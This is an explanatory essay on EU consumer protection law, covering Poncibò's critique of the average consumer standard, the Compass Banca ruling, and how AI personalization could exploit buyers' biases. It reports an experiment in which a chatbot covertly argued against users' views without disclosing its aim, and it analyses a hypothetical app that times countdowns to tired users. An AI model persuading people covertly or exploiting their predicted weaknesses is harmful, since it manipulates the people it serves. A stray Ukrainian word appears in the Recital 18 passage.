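# Cristina Poncibò on AI, Personalization and European Consumer Protection Law

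## Poncibò's work and the EU rules on unfair commercial practices

Cristina Poncibò is Professor of Comparative Private Law at the University of Turin. She writes on European consumer protection law and, in recent years, on what happens to that protection when traders use data and artificial intelligence to sell. On her university page, she describes her research as combining law, science and technology. ITCILO's *Cristina Poncibò*, a profile from the International Labour Organization's training centre in Turin, lists a doctorate in comparative law from Florence, a Cambridge master's degree in AI ethics and society, a Stanford fellowship, a visiting post at Oxford and an internship at the Italian Competition Authority, which enforces the EU rules on unfair selling in Italy. Three of her works directly concern how traders influence buyers. Incardona and Poncibò (2007), in *The Average Consumer,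 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Cognitive Revolution*, argued that EU law judges traders by the reactions of an unrealistically rational consumer. Her 2023 article *The UCTD 30 Years Later* covers unfair terms in contracts for digital services, and her 2024 chapter *AI Platforms* covers the overlap between consumer law and the EU's newer statutes on platforms and AI.

She has since returned to personalized services, this time to study enforcement. *Automating DSA enforcement* (Piovano, Vescovo and Poncibò, 2025) presents a design for software that would check whether online platforms meet the transparency duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. The software would find the panel that explains why a user is seeing an advertisement, and copy the advertiser's identity and the targeting criteria. It would also search the settings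 for a way to turn off personalized recommendations, then check whether using it visibly changes the feed, since a platform could offer a switch that does nothing. The paper leaves numerical experiments to later work and proposes that human officials confirm suspected breaches.

### What personalization adds to the seller's advantage

Jabłonowska (2023) explains in *EU consumer law and technology* that European consumer law began as a response to unequal positions in the market. Part of this inequality is what economists call information asymmetry. A trader knows what went into a product, what it cost and how often it fails, while the buyer sees the packet and the price. Incardona and Poncibò were describing this older kind of asymmetry when they wrote that the seller has "the advantage of intimate knowledge of the product", while the buyer makes many quick choices in a day. Much of EU consumer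 law responds by requiring traders to disclose the main characteristics of the goods, the full price and, where it exists, the right to withdraw from the contract.

Personalization means using data about a person to select the advertisements, rankings, prices, terms or messages they are shown. It gives the trader knowledge about the buyer. For example, a hotel booking site can record what its visitors click on, book and abandon, and software can find patterns that link those records to later bookings. When a new visitor arrives, the software estimates how likely each version of an offer is to end in a sale to someone with that visitor's history, and the site shows the version with the best estimate. This does not require anyone to know why a warning about scarce rooms works on this visitor and a discount does not. The visitor usually does not know that other versions exist.

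Personalised pricing can harm or benefit the buyer. Artigot Golobardes (2022), in *Algorithmic Personalisation of Consumer Transactions and the Limits of Contract Law*, explains this in terms of surplus, the gap between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. Suppose that a room is worth €120 to a traveller and the site charges everyone €80. The traveller's surplus is €40. A site that can predict the €120 may charge €115 instead, which leaves the traveller €5. The site can also use such predictions to offer a discount to someone who would pay only €70 and would otherwise not have booked.

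She also worries about cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from the choices a fully rational person would make. If a message about scarcity hurries the traveller into paying €130 for the €120 room, the surplus is negative, and the site has gained from a weakness it predicted. Artigot Golobardes adds that firms often collect the data from people's online behaviour without their consent or even their knowledge.

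All of this extends beyond a few large platforms. Davola, Querci and Romani (2023), in *No Consumer Is an Island*, write that most dealings between businesses and consumers now involve profiling, and they too think it could improve welfare if properly regulated. Jabłonowska notes that extracting value from data has spread from the big technology companies to other markets, including physical shops.

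### How the Directive tests a practice

The general EU law on such conduct is Directive 2005/29/EC, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). It prohibits misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair conduct by traders towards consumers before, during and after a sale, so it covers both advertising and complaint handling. National courts and authorities apply it case by case. The Directive also harmonises fully, which means that outside financial services and real estate, member states may not impose stricter rules within its field. The European Commission's wider move from minimum to maximum harmonisation was the background to Poncibò's 2007 working paper *The Challenges of EC Consumer Law*, on how the Union and its member states share responsibility for protecting consumers.

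An authority that examines a practice can work from the most specific rule to the most general.

Annex I, known as the blacklist, names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The original text had 31 entries, and later amendments have added more. A booking site breaks one of the original rules if it falsely states that a room will be available only for a very limited time, in order to rush the guest into a decision. The authority has to establish that the site did this, but does not have to show that the message changed anyone's mind or ask how a typical traveller would have read it. A 2019 reform added entries for online commerce, including a ban on search results that contain paid placements without clearly disclosing them.

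Article 6 covers misleading actions, in which a trader gives false information, or presents correct information in a way that is likely to deceive, about matters such as the product's nature, main characteristics or price. Article 7 covers misleading omissions, in which a trader leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, hides it, or gives it unclearly or too late. Under both articles, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise.

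That term includes decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, as well as decisions not to act. In *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12, 2013), the Court of Justice held that it also includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter a shop.

In *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013), the Court held that a practice that meets the conditions of Article 6(1) is unfair even if the trader took proper care. An Austrian travel agency had advertised that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this by contract but then gave rooms to a competitor.

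**Aggressive practices.** Article 8 prohibits harassment, coercion and undue influence where they significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or are likely to, and so lead to a different transactional decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists what an authority should weigh:

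- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the conduct
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour
- the knowing exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement
- onerous or disproportionate obstacles to using contractual rights, such as the right to cancel or to switch to another trader
- threats to take action that the trader cannot legally take

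The scope of the category is disputed in individual cases. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024) dealt with a case between the Italian Competition Authority and an Italian lender that sold loans together with unrelated insurance, with no time between the two signatures.

Article 5(2), the general clause, applies to unfair conduct that none of the more specific rules covers. It has two conditions. First, the practice must be contrary to professional diligence, which the Directive defines as the special skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to exercise towards consumers, in line with honest market practice or good faith in that trade. Second, the practice must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision,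 so that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made.

The clause applies only if both conditions hold, so it does not cover careless conduct that is unlikely to affect anyone's decision, or effective persuasion by a trader who meets the standard of diligence. If the booking site shows a true message, "two rooms left", only to the visitors on whom it works best, the authority would have to ask whether an honest trader in that business selects messages this way, and then whether the message appreciably impairs those visitors' ability to make an informed decision.

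The Directive is worded broadly enough to cover such techniques. Jabłonowska notes that the Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD applies the Directive's existing provisions to tracking and personalization. Under the same guidance, the term "transactional decision" is broad enough to include continuing to scroll or clicking on a link.

### The average consumer

Outside the blacklist, then, much depends on how the average consumer would react. This is a legal benchmark, defined as a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice developed the benchmark in disputes over the free movement of goods, where a strict national rule on labels or advertising could keep out products from other member states. As Incardona and Poncibò recount, the Court held in those cases that a merely abstract risk of misunderstanding did not justify a national ban on an essentially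 true statement.

The standard wording comes from *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96, 1998). The company of that name sold ready-packed eggs in Germany under the description "six-grain". Six kinds of cereal made up 60% of the hens' feed mix, and a slip of paper in each pack praised the effect of the feed on the eggs. The German authorities considered this misleading, because a shopper could conclude that the hens ate only the six cereals. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether the test was what real buyers expected or an objective idea of a buyer that judges could apply themselves. Testing real buyers' expectations might require a survey and a decision on how large a share of them had to be mistaken.

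The Court of Justice chose the second, so national judges must ask what the description would lead an average consumer to expect. The Court described that consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A judge who finds a case particularly difficult may still order an opinion poll or an expert report under national law. The Court left the German courts to decide whether the egg packs were misleading.

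Recital 18 of the UCPD adopts this formula and adds that social, cultural and linguistic factors count. It also states that courts must використовувати their own judgement, guided by the case-law, to determine the average consumer's typical reaction in a given case, rather than apply a statistical test.

Courts can therefore presume different levels of attention. In *Darbo*, the Court of Justice found that a jam label reading "naturally pure" did not mislead the average consumer, even though the jam contained the gelling agent pectin, because the list of ingredients mentioned it. This reasoning assumes that the average consumer reads the list. In trade mark law, courts use the same average consumer to decide whether buyers can tell brands apart, but they sometimes presume less attention. In *Lloyd*, the Court of Justice described a consumer who rarely compares two marks side by side and relies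 on an imperfect memory of them. In a dispute over dishwasher and washing machine tablets, the EU courts accepted that people pay little attention to the shape and colours of such everyday goods.

The relevant public can also vary. Under Article 5(2), when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the test is how it affects the average member of that group. For a toy advertisement on a children's channel, the test is how the average child in its audience would react. An advertisement for surgical instruments falls outside the Directive if it addresses only professionals.

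### The vulnerable consumer

Article 5(3) adds another benchmark for people whom the trader did not single out but whom the practice still affects. It applies when the only people whose behaviour a practice is likely to distort belong to a group that can be clearly identified, and infirmity of mind or body, age or credulity makes that group especially susceptible to the practice or the product. It must also be reasonable to expect the trader to foresee this effect. In such cases, the authority assesses the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group.

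A bank might write to all its customers about a new account with high fees, in wording that most readers see through but many people with early dementia do not. Because the letter is addressed to everyone, the rule on targeted groups does not protect those people. Article 5(3) can protect them if the bank should have foreseen the effect. The provision still allows the ordinary advertising practice of making exaggerated claims that nobody is meant to take literally.

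Under the Directive, vulnerability in this sense belongs to a group and results from the characteristics of its members. The booking site's software, however, uses the history of one visitor, who may be healthy, middle-aged and sceptical and still respond predictably to a message about scarce rooms. The authority would ordinarily judge that message by the typical reaction of the average traveller. But where a practice is highly personalized, the Commission's 2021 guidance, which does not bind the courts, allows an authority to frame the benchmark from the perspective of the single person who received it.

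## The 2007 argument against the average consumer standard

Rossella Incardona and Cristina Poncibò published their article in the *Journal of Consumer Policy* in February 2007, a few months before the deadline for member states to write the UCPD into national law. Incardona worked at the law firm Freshfields in Rome, and Poncibò held a postdoctoral grant in Turin. They examined the older judgments from which the Directive took its average consumer standard, then compared that standard with psychologists' findings about real buyers. The article predates AI-driven marketing. Its examples are food labels, celebrity advertisements and salespeople, and it describes no seller who uses data about an individual buyer.

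They concluded that the Directive should not have adopted the formula from *Gut Springenheide*, because it holds consumers to "a level of information and reasonable behaviour they do not have".

### Attention and memory in the case-law

In labelling disputes, the courts describe a diligent shopper. The jam buyer in *Darbo* reads the list of ingredients. In *Douwe Egberts*, Advocate General Geelhoed, an adviser to the Court of Justice, said this standard presupposes that consumers always take note of the label before buying a product for the first time and can assess the information on it.

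The average consumer in trade mark disputes is less capable. Lloyd, a German shoe manufacturer, wanted to stop a Dutch rival from selling shoes in Germany under the name "Loint's", and the case depended on whether buyers would confuse the two names. In *Lloyd Schuhfabrik Meyer & Co. GmbH and Klijsen Handel BV* (1999), the European Court of Justice applied the usual formula, but allowed for imperfect memory and added that attention varies with the type of goods. Incardona and Poncibò also say the Court remarked that an "inattentive purchaser" cannot be the basis for the test. That remark came from the Munich court that referred the case, so the judgment is a little more tolerant of inattention than they suggest.

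Their other main example is the dispute over detergent tablets. Procter & Gamble had applied to register the look of square tablets with coloured layers or speckles as trade marks. The EU's lower court found that shoppers pay little attention to the tablets' appearance. The company replied that the tablets were new and relatively expensive when it applied in 1998, so buyers would have looked at them closely. Incardona and Poncibò write that the Court of Justice confirmed the lower court's arguments. However, in one of its two judgments on the tablets, *Procter & Gamble* (2004), the Court of Justice held only that the level of attention was a finding of fact, which it does not review on appeal unless the lower court has distorted the evidence.

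Incardona and Poncibò find it ironic that the UCPD, which mainly concerns consumer goods, presumes an attentive buyer, while the courts excuse the same buyer from attending to some features of those goods. However, the courts seem to presume more attention where a mistake would cost more. In *Picasso v Picaro* (2006), a dispute over car names, the European Court of Justice accepted that buyers are especially attentive because cars are expensive and technically complex. The presumption also has a different purpose in trade mark law, where presuming that buyers have poor memories helps the owner of an older mark to keep out a similar one. That presumption does not settle whether a seller has misled anyone.

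Even so, the cases show that judges can describe an inattentive average consumer without abandoning the standard. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) report in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the Court of Justice later cited *Lloyd* for much the same purpose in its 2024 *Compass Banca* ruling. The Court used the judgment as evidence that the standard was realistic, although Incardona and Poncibò had used it as evidence of incoherence.

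### Why information may not help

Incardona and Poncibò think the case-law rests on an economic theory in which consumers estimate the likely results of each choice and select the one that benefits them most. They present this as an inference about the Court's reasoning. Emiliou later pointed out that *homo economicus*, the economists' term for such a person, had never appeared in the Court's case-law or the UCPD. But Advocate General Fennelly came close in an earlier case about cosmetics, where he wrote of a presumption that consumers will inform themselves about quality and price and "make intelligent choices".

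They draw their evidence against this picture from existing research and report no experiment of their own. They rely on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge uncertain options as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. They also cite the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued that manufacturers can use consumers' cognitive biases to manipulate them.

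The first objection to relying on information is that consumers have limited attention. Nobody can look at everything in a shop, and a warning has no effect on a shopper who does not notice it. Marketers therefore compete for attention before they try to persuade. Incardona and Poncibò doubt that regulators can win it simply by requiring more disclosure. Long lists may even cause information overload, in which the amount of detail confuses buyers or keeps them from choosing at all. Incardona and Poncibò cite the EU's 1994 rules on timeshare contracts, whose requirements may obscure the essential facts.

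They cite the consumer psychologist Jacob Jacoby on information overload, but the passage they quote makes a narrower point. Jacoby wrote that because consumers are selective, policymakers should care about which information consumers access rather than how much they receive. This is a good reason to choose and place the facts carefully, but it does not by itself show that a longer label leads to worse purchases.

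A shopper who does notice a label still has to interpret it. People tend to see what their beliefs and stereotypes lead them to expect, so two shoppers can get different impressions from the same packet. Shoppers also rely on memory and rules of thumb. Many buy what was good enough last time, even if they know the shop may have something better. The same person may compare expensive appliances carefully but put little thought into the weekly shopping.

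### Mood, status and trust

Even when information reaches consumers, it may not determine what they choose. Incardona and Poncibò cite research finding that people in a good mood remember more positive things about a product, judge it more favourably, decide faster and are easier to persuade. Social influence also affects what people buy. Some people buy a new car because they would be embarrassed to drive an old one, and many copy the purchases of those they admire, which is why advertisers hire celebrities. Buyers also trust people more than written information. Patients follow their doctor's advice whatever the package says, and customers rely on a salesperson whose explanation may be incomplete or ambiguous.

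Some of these habits are rational, since someone with little time may do well to follow a doctor's advice or buy a familiar brand. The examples show that people often choose without analysing the information, but not how often they choose badly as a result. They also don't measure how far any particular sales practice changes decisions, which an authority has to assess under the UCPD. Hanson and Kysar themselves acknowledged that the research yields no overall prediction of how consumers will act. The research therefore gives better grounds for criticising the old presumption than for adopting a new one.

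The most practical proposal in Incardona and Poncibò's article is to print a small amount of essential information on the product and provide the rest on the Internet and through screens, signs and leaflets in shops. The European Commission had consulted on food and other labelling in 2006, and there was general agreement that nutrition labels worked poorly but none on how to improve them. Since shoppers can rarely check quality for themselves, Incardona and Poncibò also argue that agencies and consumer associations should cooperate to make the information credible.

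They leave the question of which facts are essential to further empirical studies. The answer can affect the outcome of a case. If the list of ingredients in *Darbo* had been on a website instead of the label, a court would have found it harder to presume that the average consumer had read it.

### The vulnerable consumer and cooling-off periods

Although Incardona and Poncibò consider the average consumer standard too demanding, they reject the separate rule for vulnerable groups as superfluous and paternalistic. If a seller targets elderly people, the Directive already applies the standard of the average member of that group. If the seller addresses everyone, they think it unreasonable to demand more care from the seller than fair marketing and disclosure normally require.

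They also object to the assumption that age impairs judgement, which many elderly consumers would dispute. "Credulity" is even harder to apply, since nobody has explained how to identify a credulous group or whether it includes everyone of below-average intelligence. They fear that this uncertainty will discourage cross-border trade and support an earlier call for research into which groups are vulnerable to which practices.

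The argument that Article 5(3) is superfluous holds only for targeted selling. Without Article 5(3), an authority would have to judge the bank's letter about its new account by how the average customer would react, and customers with dementia would go unprotected. Incardona and Poncibò accept this result because they do not want to burden the trader. That is a choice about who should bear the loss, and the foreseeability requirement already limits the trader's burden.

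They also see a conflict between the average consumer test and cooling-off periods, which allow a buyer to withdraw from certain contracts within a set time. Lawmakers introduced these periods because people make rash purchases, especially under pressure from a salesperson. The law allows the purchase but gives the buyer time to reconsider, which the article calls "weak paternalism". They argue that the average consumer test makes no such allowance for human weakness.

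The right to withdraw and the ban on unfair practices can coexist more easily than Incardona and Poncibò suggest. A consumer can withdraw even if the trader has done nothing wrong, while a finding of unfairness prohibits the practice and may lead to a fine, so a legislature could reasonably set a higher bar for finding unfairness. The Directive also takes consumers' weaknesses into account. Incardona and Poncibò themselves explain that its rules on aggressive practices protect people when a seller exploits their emotions, state of mind or patience. Their objection is stronger against the rules on misleading practices, where the outcome can depend heavily on the presumption that buyers read carefully.

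### "The consumer" without the adjective

Incardona and Poncibò propose replacing both benchmarks with a test based on "the consumer". This figure would represent a whole category, as "the debtor" and "the creditor" do elsewhere in private law, and would reflect social, psychological and cultural factors. The consumer could be attentive or "naturally vulnerable", and the law would not impose an artificial level of attention. In a case like *Darbo*, a judge could ask whether people who buy jam actually read the ingredients.

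It is not entirely clear how radical this proposal is. They write that courts should interpret the average consumer standard more flexibly "or even" abandon it. They also describe their new consumer as "averagely reasonable", which brings back some of what they wanted to remove.

They also want certainty, which is the greater difficulty. Honest sellers, they write, can enter a market with confidence only if they know in advance what threshold they must meet. But in the same paragraph, they argue that what consumers reasonably need is a question of fact that only whoever judges the facts can settle, case by case. On that view, a jam maker cannot know the threshold before printing its labels.

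The existing standard has a good defence on this point, and they concede part of it. They understand why European courts wanted uniform rules that would stop over-sensitive consumers or paternalistic national authorities from blocking trade. In *Mars*, which they cite, a German association objected to ice-cream bars from France because the "+10%" band covered more than a tenth of the wrapper, so buyers might overestimate the extra quantity. The Court of Justice answered that reasonably circumspect consumers would not assume the size of the band matched the size of the increase. Without a presumption like this, a manufacturer might need different packaging for each country whose courts expected buyers to be gullible.

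Defenders of the standard also argue that it respects consumers. In *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, Dauses (1998) argued that German courts had wrongly portrayed German buyers as helpless and immature, and he preferred the Court of Justice's sensible and cautious buyer. Emiliou reads the standard as not very demanding, since "reasonably" does not mean "perfectly" and the formula mainly excludes people so credulous or careless that protecting them would be disproportionate.

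Incardona and Poncibò reply that the internal market has developed far enough to do without the formula. They could also have questioned how uniform it is, since they report that an advertisement in a language spoken in only one country is judged by the expectations of consumers there. Luzak (2020), in *The Steady Creep of an Average Consumer as a Reference Consumer*, observes that a Commission study praised the benchmark for allowing flexible decisions, which weakens the argument that it harmonises the law. But flexibility is also a problem for Incardona and Poncibò's own proposal, since a more flexible test would give national judges still more room to differ. Hinrichs and De Hert already expect diverging interpretations after *Compass Banca*, which kept the average consumer standard.

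The proposal therefore does not resolve the tension. Luzak argues, more promisingly, that an objective benchmark is useful but need not be set at the present level. The law could, for example, presume that a hurried shopper reads the front of a packet and not the back. Sellers would know this in advance, and researchers could test whether it was realistic. Incardona and Poncibò call for such research but do not say what level of attention the law should presume, or how many people a practice must mislead. If a survey found that 30% of buyers misunderstood "naturally pure", the jam maker could not tell from their test whether to change the label.

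## Cognitive bias and personalization under the average consumer standard

### A loan, an insurance policy and seven days

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided on 14 November 2024, a national court asked the Court of Justice for the first time whether the average consumer standard should take account of cognitive biases. The lender, Compass Banca, had offered borrowers insurance with their personal loans between 2015 and 2018. Some of the policies covered risks unrelated to the loan. Borrowers could refuse the insurance, but the bank presented both contracts for signature at the same time, and the Italian Competition Authority believed that many people took them for a single offer. It objected to what it called framing, which means presenting a choice in a way that steers the decision.

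Bartolini (2025), in *Il “consumatore medio” in crisi di identità*, reports that the Authority opened an investigation in 2018. The bank offered to explain more clearly that the insurance was optional and to let customers withdraw from the policy without affecting the loan, but it refused to leave seven days between the two signatures. The Authority rejected the offer, classified the practice as aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million in 2019. According to Hinrichs and De Hert, the Authority considered the conduct more serious because people who apply for loans typically need money quickly.

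The two sides disagreed about whether information was enough, much as Incardona and Poncibò had disagreed with the case law in 2007. A clearer explanation helps a borrower who thinks the insurance is compulsory, but does less for one who knows it is optional and signs anyway because the papers are ready and they need the money urgently.

An administrative court in Rome dismissed the bank's challenge in 2021. The bank appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The first was whether the average consumer should reflect bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited information, attention and ability to calculate. The others concerned whether framing was aggressive in itself, whether an authority could impose a waiting period, and who had to prove whether a practice was aggressive.

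### What the Court accepted

The Court kept the definition and explained both parts. "Reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not the details of a particular transaction. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on a European consumer law blog, infers that consumers need not search for information that the trader has a duty to provide. A consumer can be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still be influenced by cognitive biases. Besides *Lloyd*, the Court cited earlier rulings that a trader can mislead by overemphasizing some facts, and that consumers may not understand a technical offer without clear information.

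However, the Court requires an authority to do more than name a bias. The authority must prove that the practice, as the trader used it in that case, could materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably attentive person. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold. But the Court asked whether the practice was "of such a kind" as to have this effect, and the Directive also covers practices that are merely likely to distort behaviour. The authority therefore has to connect the bias to the specific offer and decision, but does not have to find a borrower who would have refused the insurance.

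The Court found that offering a loan and insurance together is not on the blacklist and is not aggressive as such, because it does not in itself involve pressure. It could still be misleading if it left borrowers believing they could not get the loan without the insurance. The Court pointed to the borrower's need for money, the complexity of the contracts, their simultaneous presentation and the short time for accepting. Most of these are features of the situation rather than biases, and they allow a judge to imagine the average consumer as someone who needs a loan that day.

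The Court also allowed the Authority to require a waiting period from a trader whose practice it has found unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. The Authority may not impose one on traders in general as a precaution. Incardona and Poncibò had seen a conflict between cooling-off periods and the average consumer test. After *Compass Banca*, an authority can apply the test and then order such a period as a remedy.

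In judgment no. 5901 of 8 July 2025, the Council of State held that framing is not in itself an aggressive practice, according to Giustizia Amministrativa, the official website of Italy's administrative courts. This appears to be its ruling on the bank's appeal. The holding follows the Court of Justice and means that an authority can call an offer aggressive only if it identifies some pressure beyond the way the offer is presented. It does not settle whether such an offer is misleading.

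In *Compass Banca*, the Court thus accepted much of the 2007 diagnosis but not the proposal to drop the adjective "average". Goanta reads the ruling as lowering the level of diligence that the law expects of consumers (*Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, Oxford Business Law Blog, March 2026). That reading is generous, since the Court presented its answer as already implied by its earlier cases. Much now depends on how national judges use the discretion the ruling left them.

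National courts had some practice in this before the ruling. *The National Lives of EU Consumer Standards*, a December 2025 review by Esposito, Grochowski and colleagues, covers case-law from 19 jurisdictions, including some outside the EU. It found that national courts broadly follow the Court of Justice but often expect consumers to put less effort into reading the fine print. Sometimes they do the opposite and reduce protection for buyers of luxury goods or sophisticated financial products. The review suggests that judges could draw on behavioural research without using technical terms, by asking how much effort a consumer should have to make.

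The review also found that courts rarely use the separate category of vulnerable consumers. Instead, they tend to consider the average member of a targeted group or refer to consumers' weakness in general. This lends some support to Incardona and Poncibò's view that the category was superfluous, although it may still provide the only protection for the people it covers.

### Testing the Court's assumptions

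Davola (2025), in *Towards the “real” consumer*, used an online questionnaire to test how realistically judges have assessed consumers' typical reactions so far. He showed 250 people in Europe labels modelled on seven product-labelling cases decided by the Court and one regulatory decision on country-of-origin labels. The respondents said what they thought the products contained or did, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Davola divided them into two groups so that he could vary the label or show some people only the front of the pack.

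| Product | The Court's position | What respondents thought |
|---|---|---|
| "All natural" jam | The claim does not mislead, since the ingredients list mentions the additive | Additives were about equally likely with and without the claim (4.93 and 4.99 out of 7) |
| Béarnaise sauce without eggs | Buyers can check the ingredients | 76% of those who saw only the front expected eggs; those who also saw the list gave eggs an average likelihood of 5 out of 7 |
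| "Clinique" cosmetic | The name does not suggest a medical product | 56% thought it had medical effects |
| Tea with pictures of fruit | The pack can mislead despite a correct ingredients list | 27% gave fruit the highest likelihood, against 9% for a plainer pack |
| "Low sodium" water | The claim can mislead even if it is correct | 52% thought it healthier than water without the claim |

The sauce result is the clearest evidence against the older case-law. Respondents had the correct ingredient list and still thought the sauce probably contained eggs. They also overestimated how diligent they were, since 75% said they always or often read labels. The jam result is harder to interpret. Davola concludes that respondents did not read the jam's ingredients carefully, but people who read the list and answered cautiously could also have given a rating near 5.

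Davola concludes that the Court's decisions mostly match how people behave, but its reasons do not. The tea and water cases support this. However, most respondents disagreed with the Court about Clinique, and the sauce result contradicts both the Court's reasoning and its conclusion. Davola also credits the Court with correctly finding the egg packs in *Gut Springenheide* harmless, although it had left that question to the German courts. Most of his respondents did not take the six-grain claim to exclude other feed, since 62% also expected oilseed meal and 59% animal protein.

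The sample was small and unrepresentative, as 79% were men, the average age was 28, and four in five had a university degree. The questionnaire asked about income in 2017, so the answers are probably several years older than the article. Participants didn't buy anything, so the results concern what people believe about a product, whereas the UCPD also requires an effect on a decision. A buyer might wrongly expect a sauce to contain eggs but be just as willing to buy it without them.

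Davola adds that the Court's rules of thumb are too crude for modern behavioural advertising. That may well be true, but his experiment used fixed labels and did not test it. He also measured several biases in each respondent. In the tea case, aversion to ambiguity explained only about 8% of the variation in responses to the label, so a single trait from a questionnaire is a poor guide to how one person will react. A trader with months of data about that person may be able to predict those reactions better.

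### An offer for a tired user

Mocanu and Sibony (2023), in *EU consumer law meets digital twins*, describe software that builds "persuasion profiles", which estimate how well different techniques will work on a particular individual. They contrast these profiles with the average consumer, an abstraction that lets courts decide without examining much evidence about real behaviour.

A hypothetical shopping app records when people use it, how quickly they type and how often they press the wrong button, and uses these signals to predict when someone is tired. At 11.40 p.m., it predicts that a user, Marta, is tired and offers her a pair of headphones for €60 instead of €80, with a ten-minute countdown. Alert users get the same discount with no countdown and have all day to decide.

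If Marta can still get the offer after the clock reaches zero, the case is easy, because the blacklist bans false time limits. Article 12 of the UCPD also lets the authority require the company to prove its factual claims. The case is harder if the offer really does expire.

The authority could then argue that the company misled her by omission, because it did not tell her that it had chosen the deadline for her. The authority would have to show that an average consumer needs this information to make an informed decision. It could also call the countdown aggressive, since a ten-minute limit puts her under time pressure, unlike the framing in *Compass Banca*. But undue influence requires the company to exploit a position of power, and a court might doubt that knowing when someone is tired gives the company that power.

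That leaves the general clause, under which the authority can reasonably argue that the company breached professional diligence, because an honest trader might use countdowns without looking for tired people to show them to. The authority must also show that the countdown is likely to materially distort the relevant consumer's behaviour.

Suppose that in the company's own trials, a countdown raises the share of alert users who buy the headphones from 3% to 3.5%, and the share of tired users from 3% to 9%. The effect looks negligible if the average consumer is alert, but the countdown triples sales if she is tired.

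The test could account for tired users in several ways. The authority could say that the company directed the countdown at tired users, and assess the average member of that group. But people enter and leave this group every night, and only the software can identify who is in it. Article 5(3) fits less well, since it covers infirmity, age and credulity, not ordinary tiredness. *Compass Banca* offers a simpler route. If a judge may consider that loan applicants normally need money, a judge can also consider that this offer reaches people late at night when they are tired. The judge would then still treat Marta as an average consumer, but in the situation the company chose for her.

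This route becomes less useful if the app gives everyone a different message. It might show Marta a countdown, tell Jonas that his friends have bought the headphones, and remind a third user of a purchase she abandoned last week. The Commission's guidance would allow an authority to assess each message from its recipient's perspective. But a judge has no general experience of how Jonas reacts to news about his friends, and thousands of separate inquiries would be impractical. The authority would do better to treat the system that selects the messages as the practice under review. It could then ask whether choosing the message with the greatest predicted effect leads users to buy things they would not otherwise have bought.

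The company is best placed to find out whether the countdown changed Marta's decision. She saw one screen and cannot know what she would have done with another. Investigators can open test accounts, but these lack her history and may never receive her offer. The company can withhold the countdown from some tired users at random and compare their purchases with those of tired users who still see it. EU rules on cooperation between consumer authorities let investigators demand data, so they could ask for the results, but there may be none if the company has never run such a trial.

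A rise in sales, even if reliably measured, does not by itself prove that the countdown impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Some of the additional buyers may be pleased with their headphones. But the UCPD's test is not statistical, so a judge may find distortion likely without experimental evidence. A company that collects signs of tiredness to time its countdowns has at least shown that it expects the timing to matter.

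### What experiments on AI persuasion add

Outside research can help show whether such an expectation is plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant to consumer law because people gave away money instead of reporting a change of opinion.

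A donation still differs from a purchase because the donor receives no product whose price or quality the AI could misrepresent. Someone who gives to a charity after hearing a good argument may also have made an informed decision, and the UCPD does not protect people from being convinced. The experiment also compared AI with human persuaders. To learn what personalization adds, an authority would have to compare personalized and uniform messages from the same seller.

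In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. A chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

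This is a good reason not to assume that hidden influence is especially powerful. It is less reassuring about the app, because the covert chatbot had to change a political view and could act only when the subject arose, while the countdown needs to affect only one small decision for ten minutes. Neither experiment tested time pressure or tiredness. An authority could cite the experiments to show that software can influence people, but under *Compass Banca* it would still have to explain why this countdown was likely to distort this decision.

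### Universal vulnerability or a more realistic average

Natali Helberger, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and colleagues would start from the relationship between the company and its users. In their work on digital vulnerability, including the 2022 article *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, they argue that anyone can be vulnerable in digital markets, because companies use data to find or create people's weaknesses and design the environment in which people choose. Vulnerability can be dispositional, meaning it exists before anyone exploits it, as when Marta is easier to hurry late at night even if no app has ever tried to hurry her.

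Digital vulnerability, a later theory by other scholars, shares the 2007 proposal's view that weakness is normal and not confined to a few groups. Incardona and Poncibò, however, traced that weakness to ordinary psychology and social life, and they worried about overburdening traders. The later theory attributes much of the problem to the trader's own system, so its supporters want companies to build fairness into their services from the start. For the app, this could mean never using signs of tiredness to time offers, so the authority would not have to decide what kind of consumer Marta is.

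Goanta objects that if everyone is vulnerable online, the word can no longer be used to identify those who most need help, such as children, people with addictions and people with poor digital skills. This is a risk if the general category replaces the specific ones. But a law could protect everyone from being shown a countdown when they are tired and still have stricter rules for children.

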